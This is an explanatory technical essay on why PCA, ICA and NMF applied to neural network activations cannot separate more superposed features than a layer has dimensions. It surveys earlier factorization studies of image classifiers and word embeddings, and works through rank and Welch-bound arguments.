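# Why PCA, ICA and NMF on activations cannot recover superposed features

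## What are superposed features, and what would it mean to recover them?

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, would like to list those features and measure each one on any given input. Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) are natural first choices because they are long-established statistical methods for breaking a large table of numbers into simpler parts. Whether they can recover the features depends on how many the layer holds and on what counts as recovering one.

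### Activation vectors and features

A layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, called the activation vector x, for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the layer has d neurons, x has d entries, and we can picture it as an arrow in a d-dimensional space called the activation space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. The word has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed three working definitions without committing themselves fully to any. They were more definite about how a feature appears in the activation vector. In what they call a linear representation, each feature has a direction w in activation space and, on each input, a value f, and the activation vector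 is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its value:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

If the n directions are the columns of a matrix W and the n values are the entries of a vector f, this becomes x = Wf. Only this last step, from f to x, is linear. The value of a feature such as "this text is in French" is a complicated function of the input, which the earlier layers compute. The equation is also an approximation for real networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) adds a constant offset, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for a remainder that the features do not explain.

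The model also assumes sparsity, meaning that nearly all the values in f are zero on any one input. This is plausible for language, since most sentences are not in French and do not mention a dog. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned about people of modest fame who presumably turn up less than once in a million tokens. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, combine the assumptions in a chain of inequalities. The features active at one time are far fewer than the neurons, the neurons are far fewer than the features, and the features are far fewer than the possible patterns of active features.

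### Three arrangements in a layer with two neurons

Some neurons stand for a single feature, but many do not, so one cannot simply read f off x. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Superposition is one explanation for them, though not the only one, as a layer with just two neurons can show. Shi and colleagues draw three versions of such a layer.

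The aligned version has two features, whose directions are the axes w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). The first neuron then equals f₁ and the second equals f₂, so finding the features doesn't require a statistical method.

If we now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), the first neuron outputs 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second 0.71(f₁ + f₂), so both neurons are polysemantic. The layer still loses no information, because the two directions remain perpendicular and rotating the activation vector back by 45 degrees returns f₁ and f₂ exactly. The neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions don't line up with the axes. We should expect this in some parts of a network where the axes have no special standing, such as the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we apply any invertible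 linear map to the word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a model's input, and undo it in the weights that follow, we get an identical model with entirely different coordinates.

This kind of repair also works when the directions are not perpendicular. Two directions 60 degrees apart still determine f₁ and f₂ exactly, because any two directions that do not lie on one line give an invertible matrix. The directions only need to be linearly independent, which is possible only if there are at most d of them.

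The superposed version has five features in the same plane, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and no two are perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, works through the case where features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1. Projecting x onto w₁ to read feature 1 then gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is the cosine of 72 degrees and comes from feature 2. The part of a feature's reading that comes from other features is called interference. It also affects features that are off. When feature 1 alone is active, projecting x onto w₂ gives 0.31 although f₂ is zero. No rotation of the plane removes the interference, because a plane can have only two perpendicular directions.

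Only the pentagon is a case of superposition. Polysemantic neurons occur in both the pentagon and the rotated version, so a neuron that responds to cats and cars does not by itself show that features outnumber neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe another way such neurons can arise, using an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for either of two, so training would favour the neuron that fires for two.

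The meaning of "superposition" has shifted somewhat. Olah and colleagues introduced the term to describe InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They also gave the geometric reason that later work relies on, which is that a space of d dimensions holds only d perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues then defined superposition as having more features than dimensions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, in which every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other and a single decoder must be able to read all of them back to a chosen accuracy. That definition would include the two directions at 60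 degrees. Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions is more useful for judging what PCA, ICA and NMF can recover, because it separates the layers where an invertible linear map could recover every feature from those where none could.

### Bases and overcomplete dictionaries

A basis of a d-dimensional space is a set of d linearly independent directions. Every activation vector x can be written as a weighted sum of the basis directions in exactly one way, so x determines the coefficients without further assumptions. The two rotated directions above are a basis of the plane.

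With more than d directions, that uniqueness is lost. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three features, red, green and blue, represented in a plane by directions 120 degrees apart. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three values leaves x unchanged. A dark red, with values (1/3, 0, 0), therefore maps to the same point as a salmon pink, with values (1, 2/3, 2/3). Black and white also share a point, so the point alone is not enough to identify the original colour.

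Sparsity removes the ambiguity. If at most two of the three values can be above zero, and none can be negative, each point corresponds to exactly one colour, and the point in question must be the dark red. This restriction also rules out salmon and white. An overcomplete dictionary uses the same principle. It is a set of more than d directions, only a few of which are used to build each activation vector. Much of the literature, including Elhage and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, calls this an "overcomplete basis". The meaning is the same, but the phrase obscures the distinction that matters most here, which is that an overcomplete set is not a basis, and its coefficients are not determined until one adds a condition such as sparsity.

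### What the three methods look for

PCA, ICA and NMF take a large sample of activation vectors and return k directions, called components. They also give each vector a score for every component, which measures how much of that component the vector contains.

PCA picks the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction perpendicular to the first in which they vary most, and so on. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, which applies PCA in biology, explains that the method produces as many components as there are variables, in the hope that the first few account for most of the variance.

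ICA searches for the directions along which the distribution of scores is least Gaussian (bell-shaped). The reasoning is that a mixture of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian, so a strongly non-Gaussian score is likely to be one of the original quantities rather than a mixture.

NMF applies to data without negative entries, such as the outputs of neurons that cannot go below zero. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of components multiplied by scores, where all component entries and scores are non-negative. Because the components cannot cancel each other, they tend to behave like parts of a whole.

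Each of the three criteria suits different assumptions about the data. Sparse features are mostly zero with occasional large values, which makes them strongly non-Gaussian and therefore better suited to ICA. However, PCA and standard ICA return at most d components. The definition of NMF allows more, but the researchers who applied it to activations chose a number of components, k, no larger than d.

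### Recovering directions and recovering values

"Recovering the features" can mean finding the directions, the columns of W, to learn which features the layer has and where they lie. It can also mean finding the values, the list f for a particular input, to learn which features are active on that input and how strongly. Shi and colleagues rank these as separate levels of claim about a network, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

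A method successfully recovers the feature directions if it returns them up to order, sign and scale, because doubling w and halving f leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both or listing the features in a different order. Prieto and colleagues measure value recovery with R², which is one minus the ratio of the estimate's mean squared error to the feature's variance. It equals 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for an estimate no better than always guessing the average.

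In the pentagon example, knowing all five directions exactly is not enough to recover the feature values. Projecting onto w₁ still returns 1.31 instead of 1, and no linear formula gives f exactly, because five unknown values have to be recovered from two numbers. Bricken and colleagues call finding the values from known directions the inner problem of dictionary learning (the search for an overcomplete dictionary), and compare it to inverting a very rectangular matrix. It has a solution only because most of the values are zero, and finding the exact solution is in general computationally intractable.

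Conversely, a vector can read a feature's value exactly without pointing in the feature's direction, even when there is no superposition. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. To read f₁ without interference, we must project x onto a vector perpendicular to w₂. The vector (1, −0.58) works, but it points 30 degrees away from w₁. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore gives each feature two vectors, a representation vector for what the feature adds to x and a probe vector for reading it out. The two coincide when the feature directions are perpendicular.

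### The exact claim

Suppose that x = Wf, with n features in d dimensions and n greater than d. A method that returns at most d component directions leaves at least n − d features without a direction of their own. This follows from counting alone, so it holds whatever criterion the method uses to choose its components and however much data it has.

Linear combinations of the k scores cannot reproduce all n feature values if those values vary in more than d linearly independent ways, because linear combinations of k numbers can vary in at most k linearly independent ways.

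Both statements concern the complete set of features. Some components, possibly as many as d, could still coincide with feature directions, and how close a given method comes to that depends on the method and the data. The statements also don't imply that information is lost. PCA with all d components only subtracts the average from the activation vectors and rotates them, so the scores still contain all the information in x. A linear reading of a single feature may also be good enough for many purposes if the interference is small.

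The proviso about values matters when features are correlated. Imagine three features in a plane, where the third feature's value always equals the sum of the other two. The values then vary in only two independent ways, so a linear map can recover all three exactly, even though the plane has only two dimensions. The three directions still can't be recovered, because the activation vectors determine only w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₃. Prieto and colleagues prove more generally that a linear decoder can recover the values when their covariance has rank at most d. They also argue that real data come fairly close to this condition, since words such as "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together. The claim about values therefore weakens gradually as features become more correlated, but the count of directions does not change.

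## How did researchers rotate and factorize activations before sparse dictionaries, and what did they get?

Before researchers trained overcomplete dictionaries, they described a layer's activations with at most d directions. Most of this work concerned convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. A CNN layer runs the same d detectors, called channels, at every position of a grid over the image, so a single image produces many activation vectors, one per position.

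### Are the neurons' own axes special?

In the early 2010s, researchers usually studied what a neuron represents by finding the images that activate it most strongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out that this practice assumes neurons are better directions to inspect than any others. To test the assumption, they picked the held-out images that activated a neuron most strongly, then did the same for random directions by picking the images whose activation vectors had the largest projection onto a random vector v.

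On handwritten digits, the images that most activated one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, while the images that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, showed the same pattern. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron axes are no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the layer's activation space as a whole.

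Szegedy and colleagues' evidence was rows of images that looked alike. This is a weak test, because a layer that is good at classification places similar images close together, so the images furthest along almost any direction will tend to look alike. They acknowledged that these images do not explain how a direction behaves on all the other inputs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted the concepts that a layer's channels detected instead of relying on visual impressions. They assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most of the labels marked exact pixels. For each channel, they marked the 0.5 per cent of positions where its activation was highest. They measured how well these regions matched each concept's labelled regions using intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the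 area they cover together. A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector. The 0.04 threshold is lenient, but they report that other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks.

They applied this score to the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. They then multiplied every activation vector by a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix Q, so that each new coordinate mixed all 256 old ones, and scored the new coordinates as if they were channels. The number of concepts with detectors fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations in the direction of Q caused smaller losses. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, the rotation should have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many did.

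The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer can undo it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same project, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked that a network can also learn from rotated activations. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the layers above from scratch, reaching 51.9 per cent accuracy on the original activations and 51.7 per cent on the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

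The neuron axes of this layer are therefore much better than random axes, at least for concepts that people have labelled. The experiment doesn't show whether they are the best axes available, because a random rotation is not fitted to the data. Another result in the longer account suggests that some networks might need a carefully chosen rotation. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales each channel, seemed to reduce the number of detectors considerably. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it acts like whitening, a linear rescaling that makes all directions uncorrelated and of equal variance. This would let the network rotate its axes freely during training.

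They also widened the layer in a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 channels, which left accuracy about the same but gave many more concepts a detector of their own. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few. The initial gain could be explained by concepts sharing channels in the narrower layer, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. They attribute the later plateau either to the limits of AlexNet or to the number of concepts useful for classifying scenes.

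### Six groups for one image

Factorization, unlike random rotation, chooses its directions to fit the activations. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used it in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) because they were designing interactive displays of what GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, detects in a photograph. The network has tens of thousands of neurons if you count every channel at every position, and even the hundreds of channels in a layer were too many to show a user. The researchers had also come across polysemantic neurons.

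Their method starts from one layer's activations on one image, which form a cube of height by width by channels. Flattening the cube gives a matrix A with one row for each position and one column for each channel, so that every row is an activation vector. NMF then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to A:

A ≈ SC

For k groups, C has k rows, each a component of d numbers. S has k columns, each holding one component's scores at all positions. The published code sets k to 6 by default.

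Each group is then shown as two pictures. The first is a heat map of where the group is active in the photograph, made by arranging its scores back on the grid. The second comes from feature visualization, which synthesizes an image that strongly activates the layer along the group's component, a direction in activation space. A user might see a synthetic floppy ear next to a heat map covering the dog's ears.

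The last step, attribution, estimates how much each group contributed to the network's output. It multiplies the group's part of each activation by how fast a class's score, such as the score for "Labrador retriever", rises with that activation, and adds up the products. This is a linear approximation to a nonlinear network. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, two of the six groups each add about 3.75 to the Labrador score and slightly lower the score for "tiger cat". Another group lowers the Labrador score by 2.1 and raises the tiger cat score by 0.8.

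Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues gave two reasons for requiring non-negative numbers. GoogLeNet's activations are already non-negative because the network uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Groups found with the constraint also seemed to them "more independent and semantically meaningful" than groups found without it. They based the claim about meaning on their experience with the displays and reported no measurement of it. They also noted that NMF groups represent the activations less efficiently.

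*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* states that the groups explain the network's behaviour on one particular image and would not be effective if reused on another, so every image needs a new factorization. Factorizing a single image's activations can work even in a layer with superposition, because only a few of the layer's features are active on that image. But groups from different images cannot be combined into an inventory of the layer's features, because nothing makes them comparable. The groups for a single image also depend on their purpose. The paper suggests factorizing the activations to show what the network detected, the gradients to show what would change its output, and the attributions to show what caused the output it gave.

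### Components shared by many images

Three months later, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, stacked the activation matrices of all the images in a set vertically before applying NMF, so that the images share the same k components and only the scores differ. As far as they knew, nobody had applied NMF to the activations of a trained network before, so the two groups probably reached the idea independently. They rejected PCA because its components can cancel one another, which makes each one hard to interpret.

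One of their image sets showed a gymnast on a beam. With k = 1, the component covered most of her body. With k = 2, NMF separated her midsection from her limbs, and with k = 3 it also separated her arms from her legs. The fourth component covered the beam. Collins and colleagues interpreted this as a hierarchy in the activation space, with clusters for parts inside a cluster for the whole. But the components depend heavily on k. The "limbs" component at k = 2 is replaced by separate components for arms and legs at k = 3, so we cannot tell from NMF alone whether the network has a feature for limbs, separate features for arms and legs, or both.

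Collins and colleagues compared the components with outlines of objects and their parts. With one component (k = 1), they used NMF to draw a box around the common object in each of 20 sets of photographs. The box was right in 42.9 per cent of cases on average, or 43.5 per cent after some post-processing, against 42.0 per cent for the best earlier method they compared. For parts, the match was best with k between 3 and 5, in networks whose deep layers typically have 256 or 512 channels. The best k was this low partly because at higher k the components began to separate parts that the labels did not, such as an ankle and a thigh. In a set of motorbike photographs, a component for people appeared only at k = 4, although people were in 60 per cent of the images. When a factorization has few components, they represent whatever is common in the data, and a feature that occurs in one image out of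 a thousand is unlikely to get its own component.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that had learned by reinforcement learning (RL), or trial and error, to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. They pooled a few thousand frames from the game and reduced a layer with 32 channels to 16 NMF components. They then looked at the parts of the frames where each component scored highest and wrote labels such as "coin" and "left edge of box". Some components responded to more than one thing. One was labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and the coin component also responded to a patch in the corner of the screen where the game displays the character's speed.

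Most components had nearly all their weight on a single channel, so NMF was largely picking out the most relevant neurons. This agrees with Bau and colleagues' finding that neuron axes can be special. Hilton and colleagues got better results when they factorized attributions instead of activations. An attribution here measures how much an activation raises or lowers the network's estimate of its future reward, so a component has to affect that estimate as well as respond to something. Attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues separated the positive and negative parts and factorized the two together.

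They then tested whether the buzzsaw component affects the network's behaviour by changing the next layer's weights so that this direction no longer affected it. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its losses to other obstacles barely changed. This is strong evidence that the direction carries information about buzzsaws and that the network uses it. But the direction does not carry all of that information. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them, so the edited network must still have been detecting visible buzzsaws in other ways.

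On unusual frames, a significant part of the attribution often lay outside the space spanned by the 16 components. Hilton and colleagues suggest this is because the factorization gives every frame equal weight, so rare frames hardly influence it. The components were easy to interpret only if the network had trained on varied data. Two researchers judged between 4 and 53 per cent of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels of the game, and between 70 and 96 per cent in networks trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call them illustrative.

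### Which components can people recognize?

Researchers had so far preferred NMF to PCA based on their impressions of their own pictures. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared the two in an experiment with human participants, reported in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They also included k-means clustering, which assigns each activation vector entirely to one of k clusters, and applied each method to the images of one class at a time.

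They first measured fidelity by rebuilding the activation vectors from k components, passing them through the rest of the network, and checking how often the predicted class stayed the same. For k between 5 and 50, PCA was the most faithful. NMF was slightly less faithful, with the gap growing as k increased, and clustering was the least faithful. PCA's lead is unsurprising, since no other set of k directions approximates the data with a smaller squared error.

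The human study reversed the ranking of PCA and NMF. Each participant saw an image with one highlighted region and chose which of five components matched it, with each component illustrated by example images. Random guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time. A total of 157 people completed the survey on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers divided them into nine groups, one for each combination of method and setting, and excluded anyone who scored below 20 per cent. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

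| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet photographs | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet photographs | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird photographs | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001 each time), but its advantage over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). Participants also described each component in one or two words. The bird photographs were the only case in which these descriptions agreed significantly more closely for NMF than for PCA.

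Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had understood a component. In the first setting, those who saw PCA components reported an average confidence of 78.3 per cent, slightly more than the 77.7 per cent in the NMF group, although they were correct about half as often. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier studies, in which researchers looked at top images and found them meaningful.

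Zhang and colleagues attribute PCA's poor result to its starting point, which is the average activation vector instead of zero. Its components can also point towards negative activations, which have no meaning in a ReLU network. The study's design may have worsened PCA's result too, because the example images were those that scored highest on each component, so participants never saw its negative end. The accuracy figures measure whether people can recognize a component, but an easily recognized component might still mix several features that tend to occur together.

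*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) kept the non-negative factorization and extended it. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the method can break a concept into sub-concepts, better estimate each concept's importance to the prediction, and trace a concept back to the pixels responsible. NMF finds concept scores by optimization, so there is no formula to differentiate when tracing them to pixels. *CRAFT* therefore uses implicit differentiation, which calculates how the optimum shifts when the input changes.

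Fel and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 classified as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The network apparently mistook the astronaut's trousers for ski pants. These two concepts plausibly explain the error without a list of everything else the layer represents.

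### Rotating word vectors with ICA

CRAFT requires non-negative activations. ReLU layers produce these, but a transformer's residual stream can contain negative values. Researchers who later factorized language model activations used semi-NMF, a variant of NMF that accepts negative inputs. ICA also accepts them, and some researchers applied it to word embeddings.

Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013 that word vectors are stable only up to a rotation, so their individual coordinates are unlikely to carry meaning. ICA suits this situation well because, after whitening, only a rotation is left to choose, and ICA finds the one that makes the scores as non-Gaussian as possible.

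Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) found in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* that a few interpretable components could describe each word's vector, and that similar components appeared in embeddings of different languages. Musil and Mareček (2024) reported that most of the ICA components they obtained from word embeddings correspond to a semantic feature. They checked this with a word intruder test, in which a person or a language model has to spot the word that does not belong among several that score highly on a component. These results are good evidence that ICA can find meaningful directions in embeddings whose original coordinates are not meaningful. They do not show how many features ICA missed, because it returned no more components than the embedding has dimensions, and the intruder test examines only those components.

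### Components for a human reader

The researchers who factorized image classifiers chose k, the number of components, to suit human viewers. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wanted to reduce the activations to a "human scale" and accepted that any grouping loses information. Zhang and colleagues showed each participant five of the ten components they had computed for a class. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which applies both PCA and NMF to CNNs, states the assumption behind this practice, which is that a CNN learns few relevant concepts and each is a linear combination of channels.

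The assumption is reasonable, even for a layer with superposition, if "relevant" means relevant to one photograph or one class. Someone who wants to know why a classifier detected a shovel on the Moon needs the two or three concepts that led to that prediction. For that purpose, leaving out everything else helps, and the total number of features in the layer matters little.

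## Why can d directions not separate more than d features?

The total number of features starts to matter when a researcher wants one list of everything a layer represents, with a score for each entry on any input. Counting is enough to show that d components cannot give each of n features its own direction when n is greater than d. Some linear algebra also shows how badly the scores must mix the features and under what conditions the mixing disappears.

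### The rank argument

A linear reading multiplies the activation vector by a fixed matrix R. If R has one row for each feature, the result is a list s of n estimates:

s = Rx = RWf

For s to equal f for all feature values, RW must be the n × n identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each diagonal entry of RW measures how strongly an estimate responds to its own feature, and the other entries in that row measure how strongly it responds to other features.

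The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent directions in which its output can vary. The n × n identity matrix has rank n. The rank of RW is at most d, because W reduces the n feature values to d numbers and R can only recombine those. RW therefore cannot be the identity if n is greater than d.

Since W turns n numbers into d, it maps at least n − d independent patterns of feature values to the zero vector. Adding one of these patterns to f changes neither x nor any estimate computed from x. This is why different colours shared a point in the earlier example.

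PCA and ICA scores are linear in x once we subtract the mean, so neither the scores nor any linear combinations of them can separate all n features. NMF finds its scores by constrained optimization, and they are linear in x only where the fit is exact and the components are linearly independent. The limit on the number of directions still applies to NMF.

### The smallest possible error

We can also calculate how far RW must be from the identity. There are n − d perpendicular patterns of length 1 that W maps to zero. The reading returns zero for each of them, so each has a squared error of 1. We can extend these patterns to a full set of n perpendicular patterns of length 1. The squared entries of RW − I add up to the total squared error over the full set, so their sum is at least n − d.

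If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, this sum is also the expected squared error over all n estimates. Shi and colleagues state the bound for every choice of W and R, so neither a better arrangement of the feature directions nor a better linear reading can bring the error below it.

R² is the share of a feature's variance that an estimate explains. When n features are estimated linearly from d dimensions, their R² values add up to at most d, so the average is at most d/n. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, a linear estimate explains at most 12.5 per cent of the variance of an average feature. Making the features rarer does not help, because their variance shrinks along with the error. Shi and colleagues give the example of two independent on-off features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension. The best linear estimate of either has an R² of exactly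 1/2, however rarely the features are active.

The total can be divided unevenly, with some features read perfectly and others not at all. Elhage and colleagues describe the division using each feature's "dimensionality", which is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and smaller for one that shares. In their small trained networks, many features had a dimensionality close to 3/4 (arranged as tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposed pairs) or 2/5 (pentagons). In such symmetric arrangements, the fraction is also the R² of the best linear reading when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

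### Contamination from the features left out

Suppose we give up on the complete list and ask for only d of the features. Call their values f_A and collect their directions in a square matrix W_A, which we assume to be invertible. The remaining n − d features have values f_B and directions W_B. Multiplying x by the inverse of W_A gives

W_A⁻¹x = f_A + W_A⁻¹W_B f_B

The first term gives the d chosen features without interference from one another, as we wanted. The second term is interference from the omitted features. A column of W_A⁻¹W_B can be zero only if the corresponding feature direction is zero, so every omitted feature interferes with at least one of the d scores. If the directions are in no special arrangement, each omitted feature interferes with all d scores.

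Reading one feature exactly requires a vector perpendicular to every other feature's direction but not to that feature's own. Such a vector exists only if the feature's direction lies outside the space that the others span. A layer with superposition can have up to d − 1 such features, because the remaining features span at least one dimension.

### Three directions in a plane

We can place the three directions of the colour example at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

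w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Since they sum to zero, we can replace w₃ with −w₁ − w₂ in the sum for x, and the third direction disappears:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ = (f₁ − f₃)w₁ + (f₂ − f₃)w₂

Even if a method exactly recovers two of the three feature directions, w₁ and w₂, its scores are f₁ − f₃ and f₂ − f₃. When only feature 3 is active, with value 1, both scores are −1 instead of 0. Choosing a different pair of the three directions only changes which feature is mixed into the other two scores.

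We could instead project x onto all three directions, or shrink those projections to reduce the error. The table compares the options for uncorrelated features with variance 1, after subtracting each feature's mean.

| Reading | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ | Estimate of f₃ | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the basis (w₁, w₂) | f₁ − f₃ | f₂ − f₃ | 0 | 3 |
| Projection onto each direction | f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃ | f₂ − ½f₁ − ½f₃ | f₃ − ½f₁ − ½f₂ | 1.5 |
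| Two-thirds of each projection | ⅔f₁ − ⅓f₂ − ⅓f₃ | ⅔f₂ − ⅓f₁ − ⅓f₃ | ⅔f₃ − ⅓f₁ − ⅓f₂ | 1 |

The last reading has the smallest possible error, n − d = 1. Each estimate is the feature's value minus the average of all three values, because that average is the only information lost when the three values are mapped to the plane.

Shi and colleagues show that, for evenly spread directions like these, plain projection has n/d times the error of the best linear reading. The factor is 1.5 here and would be 8 for 4,096 features in 512 dimensions.

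### How small can the overlaps be?

Interference comes from overlap, the dot product of two unit directions. If all the overlaps could be made tiny, the rank argument would be correct but would matter little in practice. A short calculation shows that there is a limit to how small they can be.

The matrix WᵀW holds the overlap of every pair of feature directions, with n ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those d are all equal to n/d, which makes it n²/d. This sum is also the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves a total squared overlap of at least n(n − d)/d. Dividing by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries gives the average, and the largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of the average:

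largest overlap ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which L. R. Welch published in 1974. For three directions in a plane it gives 0.5, exactly the size of the overlap between directions 120 degrees apart. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions it gives about 0.04.

In many arrangements, the largest overlap exceeds the bound. For five directions in a plane the bound is 0.61, but in a regular pentagon the directions that are not neighbours have an overlap of size 0.81. According to *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, the sets that reach the bound are equiangular tight frames, in which all pairs overlap equally and the directions cover the space evenly. *Grassmannian Fusion Frames* (2010) adds that, apart from n = d + 1, mathematicians know very few combinations of n and d for which such sets exist. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions,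 a typical pair overlaps by about 0.044, close to the bound, but the worst pair would overlap by more than 0.2.

The Welch bound still holds when each feature is read with a probe vector that differs from its feature direction, provided each probe responds to its own feature with strength 1. The overlaps that matter are then between each feature's probe and the directions of the other features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a construction in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and suitable probes still read them accurately. The bound applies to these probe overlaps because RW still has rank at most d and ones on its diagonal.

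### Why small overlaps add up

An overlap of 0.04 is negligible when only one other feature is active, but the interference in a reading is the sum over all the other active features. In an ideal layer with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, every overlap would have the minimum size of 0.041. At least half of a given feature's 4,095 overlaps share a sign, so some inputs will activate features that all push its reading the same way. If each active feature has value 1, 25 of them are enough to give an absent feature a reading of 1.03, slightly more than it would have if it were present.

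Inputs like that are rare if the signs are effectively random. Positive and negative contributions then partly cancel, so the interference grows with the square root of the number of active features. Typical interference is 0.21 with twenty-five active features and 0.41 with a hundred. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) also distinguishes the worst combination of active features from a typical one.

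*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* derives the width a layer needs in the worst case. If up to a features are active, keeping every overlap below ε/a is enough to keep the error below ε. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√d, so doubling the number of active features requires about four times the width. The paper also proves that no choice of feature directions and probes does much better, so the required width still grows nearly with the square of a, but only with the logarithm of n, the number of features. When few features are active, a linear reading can therefore keep the error below ε for a number of features exponential in d.

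This is consistent with the result that a linear reading explains at most d/n of the variance of an average feature, because the two results measure error differently. Suppose ten features are active at a time in the ideal layer. The reading of an absent feature is at most 0.41 and the reading of a present one is at least 0.63, so a cutoff at 0.5 would always tell them apart. But each feature is active on only about one input in 410, so its variance is roughly 0.0024. Interference occurs on nearly every input and has a variance of about 0.017, seven times as much. Judged by R², the projection is therefore worse than always guessing the average. It becomes a reliable detector only after the cutoff, which is nonlinear.

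### What the argument leaves possible

The rank argument rules out a linear separation of all the features at once. Methods can still find some of the directions, as the pair (w₁, w₂) did in the plane. A linear probe trained to detect one property can work very well in a layer with superposition, since that property may have a large share of the available R². So neither a successful probe for French text nor a set of d components that all look meaningful is evidence that a layer has fewer features than dimensions.

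The error bound also changes if the features are correlated. The smallest possible error is then the variance of f outside the d perpendicular directions along which f varies most, in the space of feature values rather than activations. This variance may be far less than n − d. Prieto and colleagues show that when it is zero, the interference in the best linear estimate of each feature is exactly proportional to the feature's own value, so the interference supplies part of the signal instead of corrupting it.

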